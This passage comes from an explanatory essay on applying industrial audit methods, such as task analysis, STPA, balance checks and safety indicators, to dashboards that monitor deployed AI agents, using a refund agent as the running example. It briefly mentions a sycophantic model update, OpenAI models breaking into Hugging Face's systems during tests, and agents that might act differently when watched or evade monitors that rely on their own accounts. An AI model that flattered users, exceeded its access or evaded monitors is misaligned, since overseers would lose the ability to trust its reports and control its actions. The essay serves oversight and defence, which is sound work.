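7. Test crews on a simulator, with stops, in the few scenarios where a missing reading could do the most harm.

If a later step reveals a requirement that wasn't on the list, the auditor should add it and repeat the comparison in step 4. If the walk-throughs add no requirements, the list is probably fairly good, but if every operator adds three, the auditor should go back to step 1 before paying for a simulator.

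The steps are ordered partly by effort, since an engineer can write a mass balance in a morning and a simulator study may take months. A small plant might have to stop after step 6. The audit would then have identified the missing readings, but the only evidence of how operators would cope without them would be what the operators said.

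## What dashboards for deployed AI models leave out

People who monitor a deployed AI model also depend on a screen, which can have the same five kinds of omission as a refinery's. The most important variable is whether the model's answers are right, and no instrument measures that, whereas a refinery can buy a longer level transmitter.

Take an online shop that uses a language model to answer 100,000 questions a day about refunds. Its dashboard might have these panels:

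| Panel | What it shows | What can go wrong while it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The time within which 95 or 99 percent of requests finish | The assistant quickly gives the wrong deadline |
| Error rate | The share of requests that crash or time out | Every customer gets an answer, but many answers are wrong |
| Availability | The share of the time that the service responds | The same |
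| Cost | The amount of text the model reads and writes, times the price | Shorter, cheaper answers leave out the exceptions |
| Input statistics | The length, language and topic of the questions | The refund policy changes and the questions don't |
| Quality score | Grades that people or another model give to a sample of answers | The grader doesn't know the policy either |

The first four panels would suit almost any online service. "Error rate" is the most misleading of them for a language model, because it counts only technical failures. A conventional program that can't find the refund rules usually returns an error message, but a language model may write a confident answer without them, and the panel won't count that as an error.

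For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine learning systems. About 38 percent of the problems respondents described concerned the quality of the model's output, compared with 25 percent for slow responses. Many respondents monitored their systems with Prometheus and Grafana, general-purpose tools for collecting and charting measurements from software.

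Logs and traces contain the detail behind the panels. A *log* is a time-stamped record of individual events, such as one question and its answer. A *trace* links the steps that produced one answer, including the instructions the model received, the documents the program looked up and any other software it called. An engineer can sometimes find something in a trace that no panel shows, but only if someone set up the system to record it.

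### Outcomes that arrive late or never

*Ground truth* is the outcome, learned later or by separate checking, that shows whether a model's output was right. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, points out that no part of the system compared the chatbot's claims with the actual policy. A program could have done so, because the policy was already written down.

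A bank that uses a model to approve loans may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, so its current accuracy figure describes decisions made a year earlier. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports both problems from seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations, mostly in banking and e-commerce. Teams in four sessions tracked real outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses. In three sessions, people said their system's own decisions hid the outcomes they needed.

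Two teams dealt with this by running the model on a small share of cases without acting on its predictions. A bank could do the same by approving a few applicants the model would refuse. If it approves 40 and 12 default, the estimated default rate is 30 percent, give or take about 14 points. The bank would take on 12 bad loans to get this rough estimate. People in two of the sessions said that regulation or business risk ruled out such an experiment.

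While they wait for ground truth, teams usually watch for *drift*, a change over time in the model's inputs or in the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs. Probability theory separates the two:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

where x is an input and y is the correct output for it. P(x) describes how common each input is, and P(y | x) describes which output is correct for a given input. A change in P(x) is *feature drift*, and a change in P(y | x) is *concept drift*.

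The model computes its answer from x alone. If P(y | x) changes but P(x) doesn't, the statistics of the questions and answers stay the same, and so does every panel built from them. Suppose the shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30. Customers ask the same kinds of questions and the assistant answers as before, but many of those answers are now wrong. Complaints may eventually change the mix of questions, but until then somebody has to compare the answers with the new policy to find the errors. As with the two tanks that had a gauge only on the first, the missing reading can't be calculated from the available ones.

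Feature drift is easy to detect but hard to interpret, because inputs change for harmless reasons such as a holiday or a sale. A participant told Leest and colleagues that metrics are tricky because "they naturally go up or down". The participant's team had retrained its model on data from a passing event, and performance fell when the event ended. The team reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals changed together, for example when missing values rose and predictions shifted.

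The sources disagree about how much missing ground truth matters in practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), lists it among the main barriers. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, by contrast, only 8 percent of the difficulties people described concerned the quality or availability of data, including ground truth, and the researchers concluded that it wasn't a major concern.

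The survey is weak evidence on this point. Only 34 percent of respondents, about 31 people, answered the question about difficulties, and open questions tend to bring out daily irritations such as false alarms. People may also fail to mention something they have never had, much as students overlooked the branches missing from a fault tree. The NIST report records what experts said and wrote, which is good evidence that a gap exists but doesn't establish how many systems have it.

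### A failing group inside a healthy average

Suppose that 5 percent of the shop's customers write in Portuguese, and that the assistant gets 5 percent of answers wrong in every language. After an update, it gets 40 percent of the Portuguese answers wrong and the rest are unaffected. The overall share of wrong answers becomes

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%

Portuguese speakers now get 2,000 wrong answers a day instead of 250, but the overall figure has risen by only 1.75 percentage points.

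That assumes someone grades every answer. If the shop grades a random 200 a day, chance alone can move the daily figure up or down by up to about three points, which is enough to hide the rise. A week's 1,400 grades would probably reveal it. By then Portuguese speakers would have received more than 12,000 extra wrong answers, and the average still wouldn't show who was affected.

The same 200 grades are more useful if the shop splits them by language. About ten will be for Portuguese answers. At the normal error rate, three or more of those would be wrong on only about one day in 87. At the new rate, this would happen on five days out of six, so an alarm set at three wrong answers would probably sound on the first day.

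But splitting also causes more false alarms. With 20 groups of ten answers each, at least one group would set off such an alarm by chance about one day in five. The shop could respond to an alarm by grading another 50 answers from that group, which is much less work than grading 50 from every group every day.

Teams in four of the seven focus groups did track subgroups separately, such as countries or types of customer. This also helped one team diagnose a problem. When its predictions shifted, some subgroups had more false positives and others more false negatives. Because every subgroup had changed, the team suspected an internal fault, and it turned out that a system supplying the data had failed.

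A team can split its figures only by attributes it records. A participant in the NIST workshops said the stakes depend on who is using a system, giving children and doctors as examples. A company may have good privacy reasons for not knowing which of its users are children, but then it can't tell whether they have a problem that doesn't show up in its average.

Averages can also hide a loss of variety. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Each answer could pass inspection on its own, so only comparing answers would have shown the change.

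### Requests and users outside the sample

Small samples often miss rare failures. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and reveals another customer's address in one of every 10,000, or ten times a day. A reviewer who reads 500 random answers a day will find a leak about once every 20 days, during which about 200 occur. Searching every answer for addresses would work much better, but someone has to anticipate that failure.

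Some requests never reach the log. Rao and colleagues describe employees who have an approved AI tool at work but use personal accounts for certain questions. The employer's dashboard covers only the approved tool, and employees may well prefer personal accounts for the questions the employer would most want to know about. Other records exist but are in separate systems that nobody has connected, or contain personal data that the company can't legally share with whoever is investigating.

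User feedback doesn't fill the gap very well. A workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Customers who don't realise an answer is wrong also have no reason to complain about it.

A system's figures can look better when people give up on it. If half of the Portuguese speakers stop using the refund assistant, it handles 97,500 questions a day and gets 5,750 of them wrong. The overall error rate falls from 6.75 percent to 5.9, though the assistant hasn't improved. A panel showing the number of questions in each language would reveal the drop in Portuguese.

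### Changes to prompts, tools and upstream data

Besides its model, the refund assistant relies on a *system prompt* (the standing instructions that the shop adds to every question), a search tool, a copy of the refund policy and a database of orders. Different teams may maintain these, and another company may run the model. A change to any of these parts, including the model, can change the answers even if the questions stay the same.

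Faulty or missing data was the most common failure in the focus groups, coming up in six of the seven. One team discovered after several months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change at the source of the data. Only two of the seven sessions included a team with a map of how data flowed through its system, so most teams had to trace such faults by hand.

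The teams often had the information they needed. Leest and colleagues found that companies recorded the versions of their code and settings but didn't connect them with the monitoring charts. This omission from the display is fairly easy to fix by drawing a vertical line on the chart of predictions at each change. An engineer who sees a jump just after a line knows where to look first, though two changes on the same day would still be hard to separate.

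Boundaries between teams are harder to deal with. A machine-learning team may rely on the data team to check the data, as the supervisors at Buncefield relied on a gauge while a neighbouring company controlled the flow. A participant from a bank wanted data-quality checks at every interface between systems, but more checks bring more false alarms, and two of the teams already had many.

Some of these gaps appear when a prototype goes into service. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 practitioners about this step. Developers usually build a first version in a *notebook*, a document that mixes code with its results, so they see tables and charts as they work and can notice anything odd. Nobody looks at those intermediate results once the finished system is running. The researchers call the missing checks "oversight debt", because the team has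 to build automatic substitutes for the checks developers used to make by eye.

Published monitoring methods are also incomplete. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that most concentrated on the step that turns an input into an output. None covered everything from data preparation to the effect on the business.

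### What happens after the answer

Suppose the assistant now drafts replies for the shop's staff, who read each draft before sending it. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong and the staff correct four out of five of those, 1 percent of customers get a wrong reply. After a few good months, the staff may stop reading carefully enough to catch the errors. Then 5 percent of customers get a wrong reply, although the model and its panels haven't changed. To notice the change, the shop would have to track how often staff edit the drafts, but fewer edits could also mean that the drafts have improved. The shop could find out which explanation is right by planting a few wrong drafts and counting how many the staff correct.

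In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. Anyone monitoring ChatGPT would have seen a completed request and a plausible answer, because the harm depended on the lawyer using that answer in a filing without checking the citations. Rao and colleagues found the widest range of gaps in monitoring how people interact with AI, one of their six categories. Workshop participants asked, for instance, how to document changes in people's behaviour as they get used to a system.

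Programs also act on a model's outputs. For example, a bank may block a payment when a fraud model's score exceeds 0.8. If the bank installs a better model whose scores run lower, it has to lower the threshold or more fraudulent payments will get through. Teams in four of the focus groups tracked measures of their systems' actions, such as the rate of interventions, and some set alarms on these measures for this reason.

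The gap is wider for an *agent*, a model that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. Suppose the shop lets its assistant issue refunds. The assistant sends a request to the payment system, gets no reply within ten seconds, and sends another, which succeeds. The trace shows one failure and one success. If the payment system processed the first request but was slow to reply, the customer has received two refunds. The trace is a stand-in reading, like the lamp for the relief valve at Three Mile Island, because it records commands and replies. The shop has to compare it with the payment system's accounts, which show the refunds actually made.

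The agent's final message alone would reveal even less. Naveed and colleagues note in their review that a correct answer can hide repeated loops, unnecessary tool use or an unsafe action. They recommend monitoring the sequence of steps as well as the result. That sequence may cross several companies' systems, and according to the NIST report, there is still no standard way to identify an agent, so a company may not be able to tell which agent made a change.

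### Problems that the developers' own checks missed

Companies that build AI models have more data than their customers do, but they miss problems too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said that none of the measures it used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy. User ratings are a poor substitute because people may like an answer for agreeing with them. The problem was known at the time, and participants at the NIST workshops in April and May 2025 asked how to monitor for it.

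OpenAI lacked a measure of one particular quality, but a few months later Anthropic had trouble detecting a more general decline in its model's answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September. Anthropic's evaluations didn't catch the problem. Users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't easily tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback until they became more frequent and persistent late in the month.

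An intermittent fault, like a failure confined to one group, barely changes an average because most requests are fine. It is harder to isolate, since the affected requests may share nothing that the company recorded. The model's version number doesn't help either. According to the blogger and programmer Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, one of the disruptions that August lasted 56.5 hours and was caused by an upgrade to the software that runs the model, not a change to the model.

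Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, says that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had complained about its quality for two months and that Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the software around the model. One began on 26 March 2026, when Anthropic changed the tool to delete Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, so that old sessions would resume faster. The tool should have done this only once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

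The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Anthropic says two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

Users also complained separately that usage limits ran out too quickly, which was another clue. The repeated deletions prevented the system from reusing stored work from earlier in a session, and Anthropic believes this caused those complaints. A chart of how often stored work was reused, marked with the date of each change, might have shown the connection between the two sets of complaints sooner, though this is easier to propose now that Anthropic has published the explanation.

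Customers of these companies see even less. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that only the tool's most detailed logs showed this. One user pointed out that a programmer working with the tool notices a drop in quality, but in an automated process it may stay hidden until three tasks later. These are comments from an online forum, so they don't establish how often this happened, but showing which model did each task would take very little effort.

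### How often failures go unnoticed

Bajaj gives the most direct figure, based on public incidents documented in court papers, regulators' files, company reports and the press. In 19 of 36 incidents (53 percent), no alarm sounded, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

The 53 percent figure needs a good deal of caution. Bajaj, the preprint's only author, decided which incidents counted as silent. A second person classified 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed every time, but this didn't test the label "silent". Five of the 19 silent incidents are evaluation failures, which the preprint treats as silent by definition. Without that category, the figure is 14 out of 31, or 45 percent. The preprint also describes its sample as "50 real-world production incidents", but 14 of them are composites that Bajaj constructed. The 53 percent excludes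 these composites. The preprint's sources include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software, not an AI model.

The selection of incidents could bias the result in either direction. Faults that an alarm catches within minutes rarely end up in court, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. The collection also can't include failures that nobody has discovered, which makes silent failures look rarer. The preprint supports the claim that serious AI failures often escape monitoring, but 53 percent isn't a usable estimate for any particular system.

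In the survey of 91 practitioners, about 75 percent of those who monitored their systems had encountered problems after deployment, compared with about 48 percent of those who didn't. Monitoring is unlikely to cause problems. The unmonitored systems may have been simpler, or their owners may have failed to notice problems. The group without monitoring had only about 20 people, so the difference could also be partly chance. Even with monitoring, about 40 percent of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took them three days or more.

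Buying a better tool may help, but there is little evidence to guide the choice. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 39 of which were the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tried it on a live system.

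## Whether the audit methods work on AI dashboards

The online shop's refund assistant is a good test of the audit methods because it can answer questions and pay out money. Suppose the shop has turned it into an agent that issues refunds without anyone's approval. Each day it answers 100,000 questions and pays 4,000 refunds, or about 167 an hour, averaging $40 each. It can search the refund policy, look up an order, send a request to the payment system and email the customer. An engineer on call watches the dashboard and can disable the refund tool or restore an earlier version of the agent.

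### Decisions at two in the morning

Suppose an alarm wakes the engineer because refunds have risen by 30 percent. The agent may have a fault, or the shop may have sold a bad batch of kettles that customers are right to send back. The engineer wants to stop wrong payments without holding up refunds the shop owes. A task analysis of the next hour would produce rows like these:

| Decision | Quantity needed | Compared with | What the dashboard gives |
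|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent at fault? | Money refunded on each order | Price the customer paid | Total number of refund requests |
| Disable the refund tool? | Money going out wrongly per hour | Customers who would have to wait | Neither |
| When to disable it? | Refunds requested but not yet confirmed | Zero | Nothing |
| Restore an earlier version? | Which parts changed, and when | Time the rise began | The model's version number |
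| Did it work? | Refunds paid since the change | Zero, or the normal rate | "Command sent" |

The last row contains a stand-in reading, because the screen shows only that the engineer has turned the tool off. If a few copies of the agent are still running with the old settings, they keep using the tool and money keeps going out.

The time an engineer has to respond depends on how fast the shop is losing money. If a fault pays 5 percent of refunds twice, the shop loses about $333 an hour, so an engineer who must keep the loss within $2,000 has six hours. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and pays a refund every second, the shop loses $2,000 in 50 seconds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies timing as a difficulty in supervising AI, because people and AI can work at such different speeds. A better chart won't help with a 50-second deadline,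 so the shop needs an automatic limit on refunds per minute. Similarly, the evidence from Chernobyl supported an automatic shutdown more than another dial.

Disabling the tool also delays refunds. If staff can process 50 refunds an hour by hand, the queue grows by 117 an hour and reaches about 700 customers after six hours. Like the level in a tank, it rises when inflow exceeds outflow, but a dashboard that covers only the agent won't show the queue.

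Restoring an earlier version can bring back old errors. If last month's version includes a copy of the old policy, with its 60-day refund period, the engineer would fix the double payments but bring back the wrong deadline. The model's version number doesn't show which policy is included.

Task analysis works well here because the engineer makes only a few decisions, which an analyst can list. It is harder to apply to the agent's own work, since nobody has written a procedure for 100,000 different conversations.

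### The agent as a controller

STPA treats the agent as a controller whose main action is paying a refund. That action is unsafe if the shop has already paid, if the customer isn't owed the money, or if the order belongs to someone else. Failing to pay a refund that the shop owes is unsafe too. To avoid these mistakes, the agent needs feedback on several variables:

| Variable in the agent's process model | Feedback that updates it | How the feedback can fail | Feedback to add |
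|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the shop has already paid | Reply from the payment system | It arrives after the agent has stopped waiting | A search of the payment records before any second request |
| Whether the policy allows a refund | The agent's copy of the policy | The copy is out of date | The copy's date, checked against the current policy |
| Whose order it is | What the customer types | The customer lies or mistypes | The identity from the customer's login |
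| Whether the goods have come back | The customer's word | The parcel never left | The warehouse's scan of the parcel |

The engineer is also a controller, one level up, but is missing different feedback: which version is running, whether the refund tool is really off, and whether a colleague has just changed something else.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar case, an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the reason to a colleague. They adapted the steps of STPA by asking what each affected person values, turning those values into losses, and deriving requirements from the losses. They then rewrote the requirements as rules that a program can check. For example, the agent must send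 one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

A separate program, not the agent, would enforce these rules. It would intercept each request and block it, allow it, require another step or ask the user. For the refund agent, one rule might block a second refund request on an order until a search of the payment records has come back. The agent then wouldn't need to interpret the missing reply correctly.

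Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, searching every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. But they hadn't yet built the program that intercepts requests from a working agent. They also deliberately chose a narrow agent, because it is hard to write precise requirements for one that can do almost anything.

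### Balancing the log against the ledger

The payment system keeps a ledger, a record of the money that has actually left the shop's account. For each order i, a program can calculate

dᵢ = refunds paid on order i in the ledger − refunds confirmed on order i in the agent's log

Every dᵢ should be zero. If the log contains 4,000 confirmed refunds and the ledger 4,060, the shop has probably paid 60 customers twice, at a cost of $2,400.

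Comparing only the totals can miss errors. If the shop pays 60 refunds twice and a bank rejects another 60 that the log lists as confirmed, the totals match but 120 orders are wrong. The program therefore has to match refunds by order number.

This check is more precise than a material balance in a refinery, because money is counted in whole cents with no meter error. The only complication is the delay before payments reach the ledger. If the delay is up to five minutes, about 14 payments are in transit at any moment, so the program should leave out refunds less than five minutes old.

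The balance is useful only because the agent doesn't write the ledger. If a developer filled the dashboard's "refunds paid" panel from the agent's log, which is easier than connecting to the payment system, the two figures would always agree, even if the log was wrong. This is the same mistake as calculating a tank's inflow from its own level gauge.

An even better repair is to prevent the double payment by giving each refund a fixed identifier, so that the payment system recognises and ignores a repeated request. The shop can then use the balance to check that the identifiers work.

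Matching the log to the ledger doesn't show that a customer was owed the money, because a refund that breaks the policy appears in both. The shop can catch some of these refunds by checking another independent record. If 3,400 of the day's refunds were for returned goods and the warehouse scanned only 3,150 of the parcels, someone should look into the other 250, though some may just be late.

Wrongly refused refunds are harder to find, because no money moves and no parcel arrives. Suppose the agent refuses 2,000 requests a day and 2 percent of the refusals are wrong. Neither balance would reveal the 40 wrong refusals, so staff would have to read a sample of refusals. An auditor can find such gaps without the observability test's equations by asking whether a good agent and a bad one could produce the same readings.

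### Records for a reconstruction

To reconstruct a wrong refund a month later, an investigator would need:

- the customer's messages and the agent's replies, word for word;
- the versions of the model, system prompt, policy and tools in use at the time;
- every request to a tool and every reply, with times;
- the matching entries in the ledger;
- what the dashboard showed, which alarms sounded and what the engineer did.

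Many monitoring tools redraw a chart from the latest data whenever someone opens it, so a chart from 2 a.m. may later include figures that hadn't arrived by then. An investigator looking at the redrawn chart could blame an engineer for missing something that wasn't on the screen at the time.

But privacy is a reason to log less. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that logs the time, model and settings of every call to a language model, but by default stores only a *hash* of the text, a short fingerprint that can show whether someone has altered the text but can't be used to recover its words. If the shop logged its agent this way and kept no other copy, an investigator could verify a transcript that a customer supplied, but couldn't find out what the agent wrote to anyone else.

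The investigator may also want to rerun the agent. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one normal answer doesn't rule out a fault. If a fault appears in 5 percent of runs, the investigator needs 59 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The company that supplies the model may also have withdrawn the version the agent used.

During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. The news site The Decoder reports that METR, which tests AI models, says a thorough inquiry would need complete transcripts or environments,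 interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved.

### Trials of STPA on AI systems

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) and *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) examined STPA for machine learning alongside FMEA, the older method of listing how components fail.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, fully analysed three cases: a system that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses automatically, and a group of systems that turn text into images. The researchers had access to people who knew the systems. For the insulin case, the lead researcher met monthly for eight months with two machine-learning researchers, one of whom developed algorithms for insulin injection. For the image case, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

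The analysis found missing feedback between teams. Developers of image models often use data that another group collected earlier, with no way to report problems to that group. The analysis also identified hazards that testing the model alone wouldn't reveal. For example, the sepsis model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misunderstood its alarm.

Rismani and colleagues had to adapt the method because an AI system may be under a person's control in one setting and control people in another. If a hospital requires doctors to act on the sepsis alarm, for example, it is effectively a controller. They also added a cause the standard method doesn't usually cover, in which a model's abilities change after an update but its safeguards don't. None of the three systems was an agent.

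A later trial studied a system more like the refund agent. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found four control actions with no named owner, including pausing or restricting the system. The documents named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody who could reduce it. The shop should check who can pause or restrict its refund tool, because an engineer who sees the fault at 2 a.m. but needs a sleeping manager's permission can't meet the deadline.

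Carlucci and colleagues also found that feedback can come late. Companies described automated monitors that review an agent's work after a session ends, when the agent's code may already be in use. Similarly, a grader that reads the refund conversations overnight can measure the damage only after it has happened.

These findings are based only on what companies have published, so an owner may exist inside a company without appearing in any public document. The researchers say other analysts could reasonably have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. They did not rank the hazards they found because they had no data on how often they occur.

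*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published safety argument for an AI agent and identified causes of harm that the argument didn't cover. To show how much effort the method takes, Mylius cites a trial at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, which is little effort for a large company. According to the trial's report, the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done it earlier. But one of the report's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and it is easier to identify the incidents an analysis would have prevented after they have happened.

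These trials show that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems and get a plausible list of missing feedback. None compared its list with later incidents, or with a list from an equally experienced team using another method.

### Putting a measurement on each assumption

Makers of self-driving vehicles do something similar under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. They write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. They also track *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the argument still holds. If an indicator crosses its threshold, part of the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

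For the refund agent, the indicators might be:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches the payment records before retrying | Retries without a search | None |
| The payment system replies within ten seconds | Share of replies that take longer | 0.1 percent |
| The agent uses the current policy | Time between a policy change and the agent's new copy | One hour |
| The engineer can stop refunds quickly | Time from the command to the last payment, in a monthly drill | One minute |

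The agent stops waiting for a reply after ten seconds, and a late reply can lead to a double payment. An ordinary dashboard might show response times without explaining why 11 seconds is worse than nine. The indicator links the ten-second limit to the risk of double payment, so when a reply takes longer, an engineer knows which part of the safety argument has failed.

Indicators therefore protect against assumptions that have stopped being true, but not against assumptions that nobody wrote down. If the shop never considered that a customer might use someone else's order number, it won't have an indicator for that. STPA can supply some of the missing assumptions, since every entry in the "feedback" column of an STPA table is an assumption.

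### Where the methods break down

The balance check works on refunds because money is conserved, but it can't catch wrong answers. If the agent gives a customer the wrong deadline, the error doesn't create a mismatch in any other record. The shop can compare an answer with the policy when the policy covers the question, but many questions need judgment, such as whether a scratched kettle counts as "unused".

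There is also no complete list of harms. Vicente and Rasmussen didn't have to list every fault in a plant because most faults disturb a mass or energy balance. A customer can ask the refund agent about anything, including whether the scratched kettle is safe to use, and a dangerous answer wouldn't disturb any such balance. People also disagree about what counts as a harm. Rismani and colleagues listed loss of creativity and loss of diversity in their analysis of image generators, and two analysts might measure either one quite differently.

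The agent's process model is also hard to audit. An analyst can look up the level that a refinery's automatic controller is using, because it is a number in memory. With a language model, the analyst can see the input and output text, but there is no agreed measure of the state in between. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they had limited insight into what their models had learned and limited control over it. So an audit can confirm that the agent received the payment record, but not that it took the record into account.

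Frequent changes quickly make an audit out of date. If the agent has five parts and each changes every two weeks, something changes about every three days, while a thorough audit could take a month. Carlucci and colleagues describe a more specific danger, in which a company installs a new model overnight but its monitors are still adjusted to the old model's behavior. The shop can limit the work by recording which rows of the audit depend on which part, and rechecking only those rows after a change. Mylius argues that STPA helps with this because each finding can be traced to a particular action and loss. But a new model may affect every row, in which case the shop would have to recheck them all.

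Finally, the monitor is often a model itself. Suppose 5 percent of the agent's answers are wrong, and a grading model flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. It flags 8.75 percent of all answers. The shop can work back to the true error rate with

e = (f − a) / (s − a)

where f is the share of all answers flagged, a the share of right answers flagged and s the share of wrong answers flagged. This gives (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 5 percent. Now suppose an update to the grader means that it flags only 40 percent of wrong answers. The share of answers flagged drops to 6.75 percent, and the formula, still using the old value of s, gives an error rate of 2.3 percent. The dashboard shows the agent's errors falling by half, when all that has changed is that the grader has got worse.

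To catch this, the shop has to test the grader regularly on answers that people have already marked. Checking it with a second model may help less than it seems, because both models may misread the policy in the same way.

Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to draft STPA analyses. The hazards they found included an unlogged call to the model, instructions that changed between runs, and a tampered system description that steered the result. They then had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of their 29 safety principles it rediscovered. It found 26 with two stronger models and 15 with a weaker pair. If an auditor relies on a model to list missing variables, the list will therefore probably depend on which model they use.

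### Whether AI needs new methods

The case for reusing the old methods is that the engineer on call, like any other operator, needs information to make decisions. This holds whether or not a language model resembles a refinery. Most of the missing items in the engineer's table are also simple facts held in ordinary databases, such as whether the shop has paid and which policy is in use, so the shop could add them to the dashboard within weeks.

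Testing is also easier with software. The shop can run a copy of the agent with a dummy payment system, delay some replies on purpose, and ask engineers how many customers have been paid twice. It can repeat the fault a thousand times overnight, whereas a nuclear simulator study may have only six crews. The engineers' time is still limited, but the shop can test every alarm without them.

A sceptic would answer that these are the easy omissions. They concern the software around the model, and fixing them all won't tell the shop how many answers are wrong. A dashboard that has passed a long audit may even make people overconfident, as a tidy but incomplete fault tree does. The auditor can reduce this risk by leaving the space for answer quality visibly blank, with the date and size of the last human check beside it, instead of filling it with a grader's score.

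The best argument for new methods is that the old ones can show what is missing from a display but don't provide a way to measure it. If nobody can measure whether an agent's answers are right, or determine why it gave them, the money may be better spent on research into measurement than on another audit. An agent, unlike the liquid in a tank, might also change its behaviour because it is being monitored. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that one of their methods, which looks for problems in normal variation, assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls. An agent that had learned to evade its monitor would break that assumption.

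Both points are sound, but they are better reasons to add methods than to drop the old ones. A researcher who develops a new measure still has to know who needs it, for which decision and how soon, and a task analysis provides that. Monitors are easiest for an agent to evade when they depend on the agent's own account, and harder to evade when they use a ledger the agent can't write to. The old methods seem well worth using on an agent's actions, where independent records exist, but much less adequate for its answers.

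### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets monitoring duties for *high-risk* AI systems. The refund agent probably isn't one, since the Act's list covers uses such as hiring, exam marking and assessing creditworthiness, but not ordinary customer service. A bank's loan model would normally count as high-risk.

The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

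Four articles matter most for monitoring. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the company that uses it the deployer:

| Article | Who has the duty | What the Act asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation | Which events those are |
| 14 | Provider | People overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it | Which readings they need, and how quickly |
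| 26 | Deployer | Competent people oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions for monitoring it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months | What to do if the instructions omit something |
| 72 | Provider | A documented plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life | Whether the plan covers everything the overseers need |

None of these articles explicitly requires a check for missing variables. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires that people overseeing the system be able to notice anomalies, and they can't notice one in something the interface doesn't show. A provider that wrote an information-requirement table and compared it with the screen would have good evidence that it had met this duty. But a provider could also offer a dashboard, a stop button and a training course as evidence, and the article gives no method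 for checking that the dashboard is complete.

Carlucci and colleagues make a related criticism of current AI regulation. They say it generally relies on descriptions of controls and doesn't require figures showing whether those controls still work. They suggest auditors look at measures such as the time between an alarm and an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

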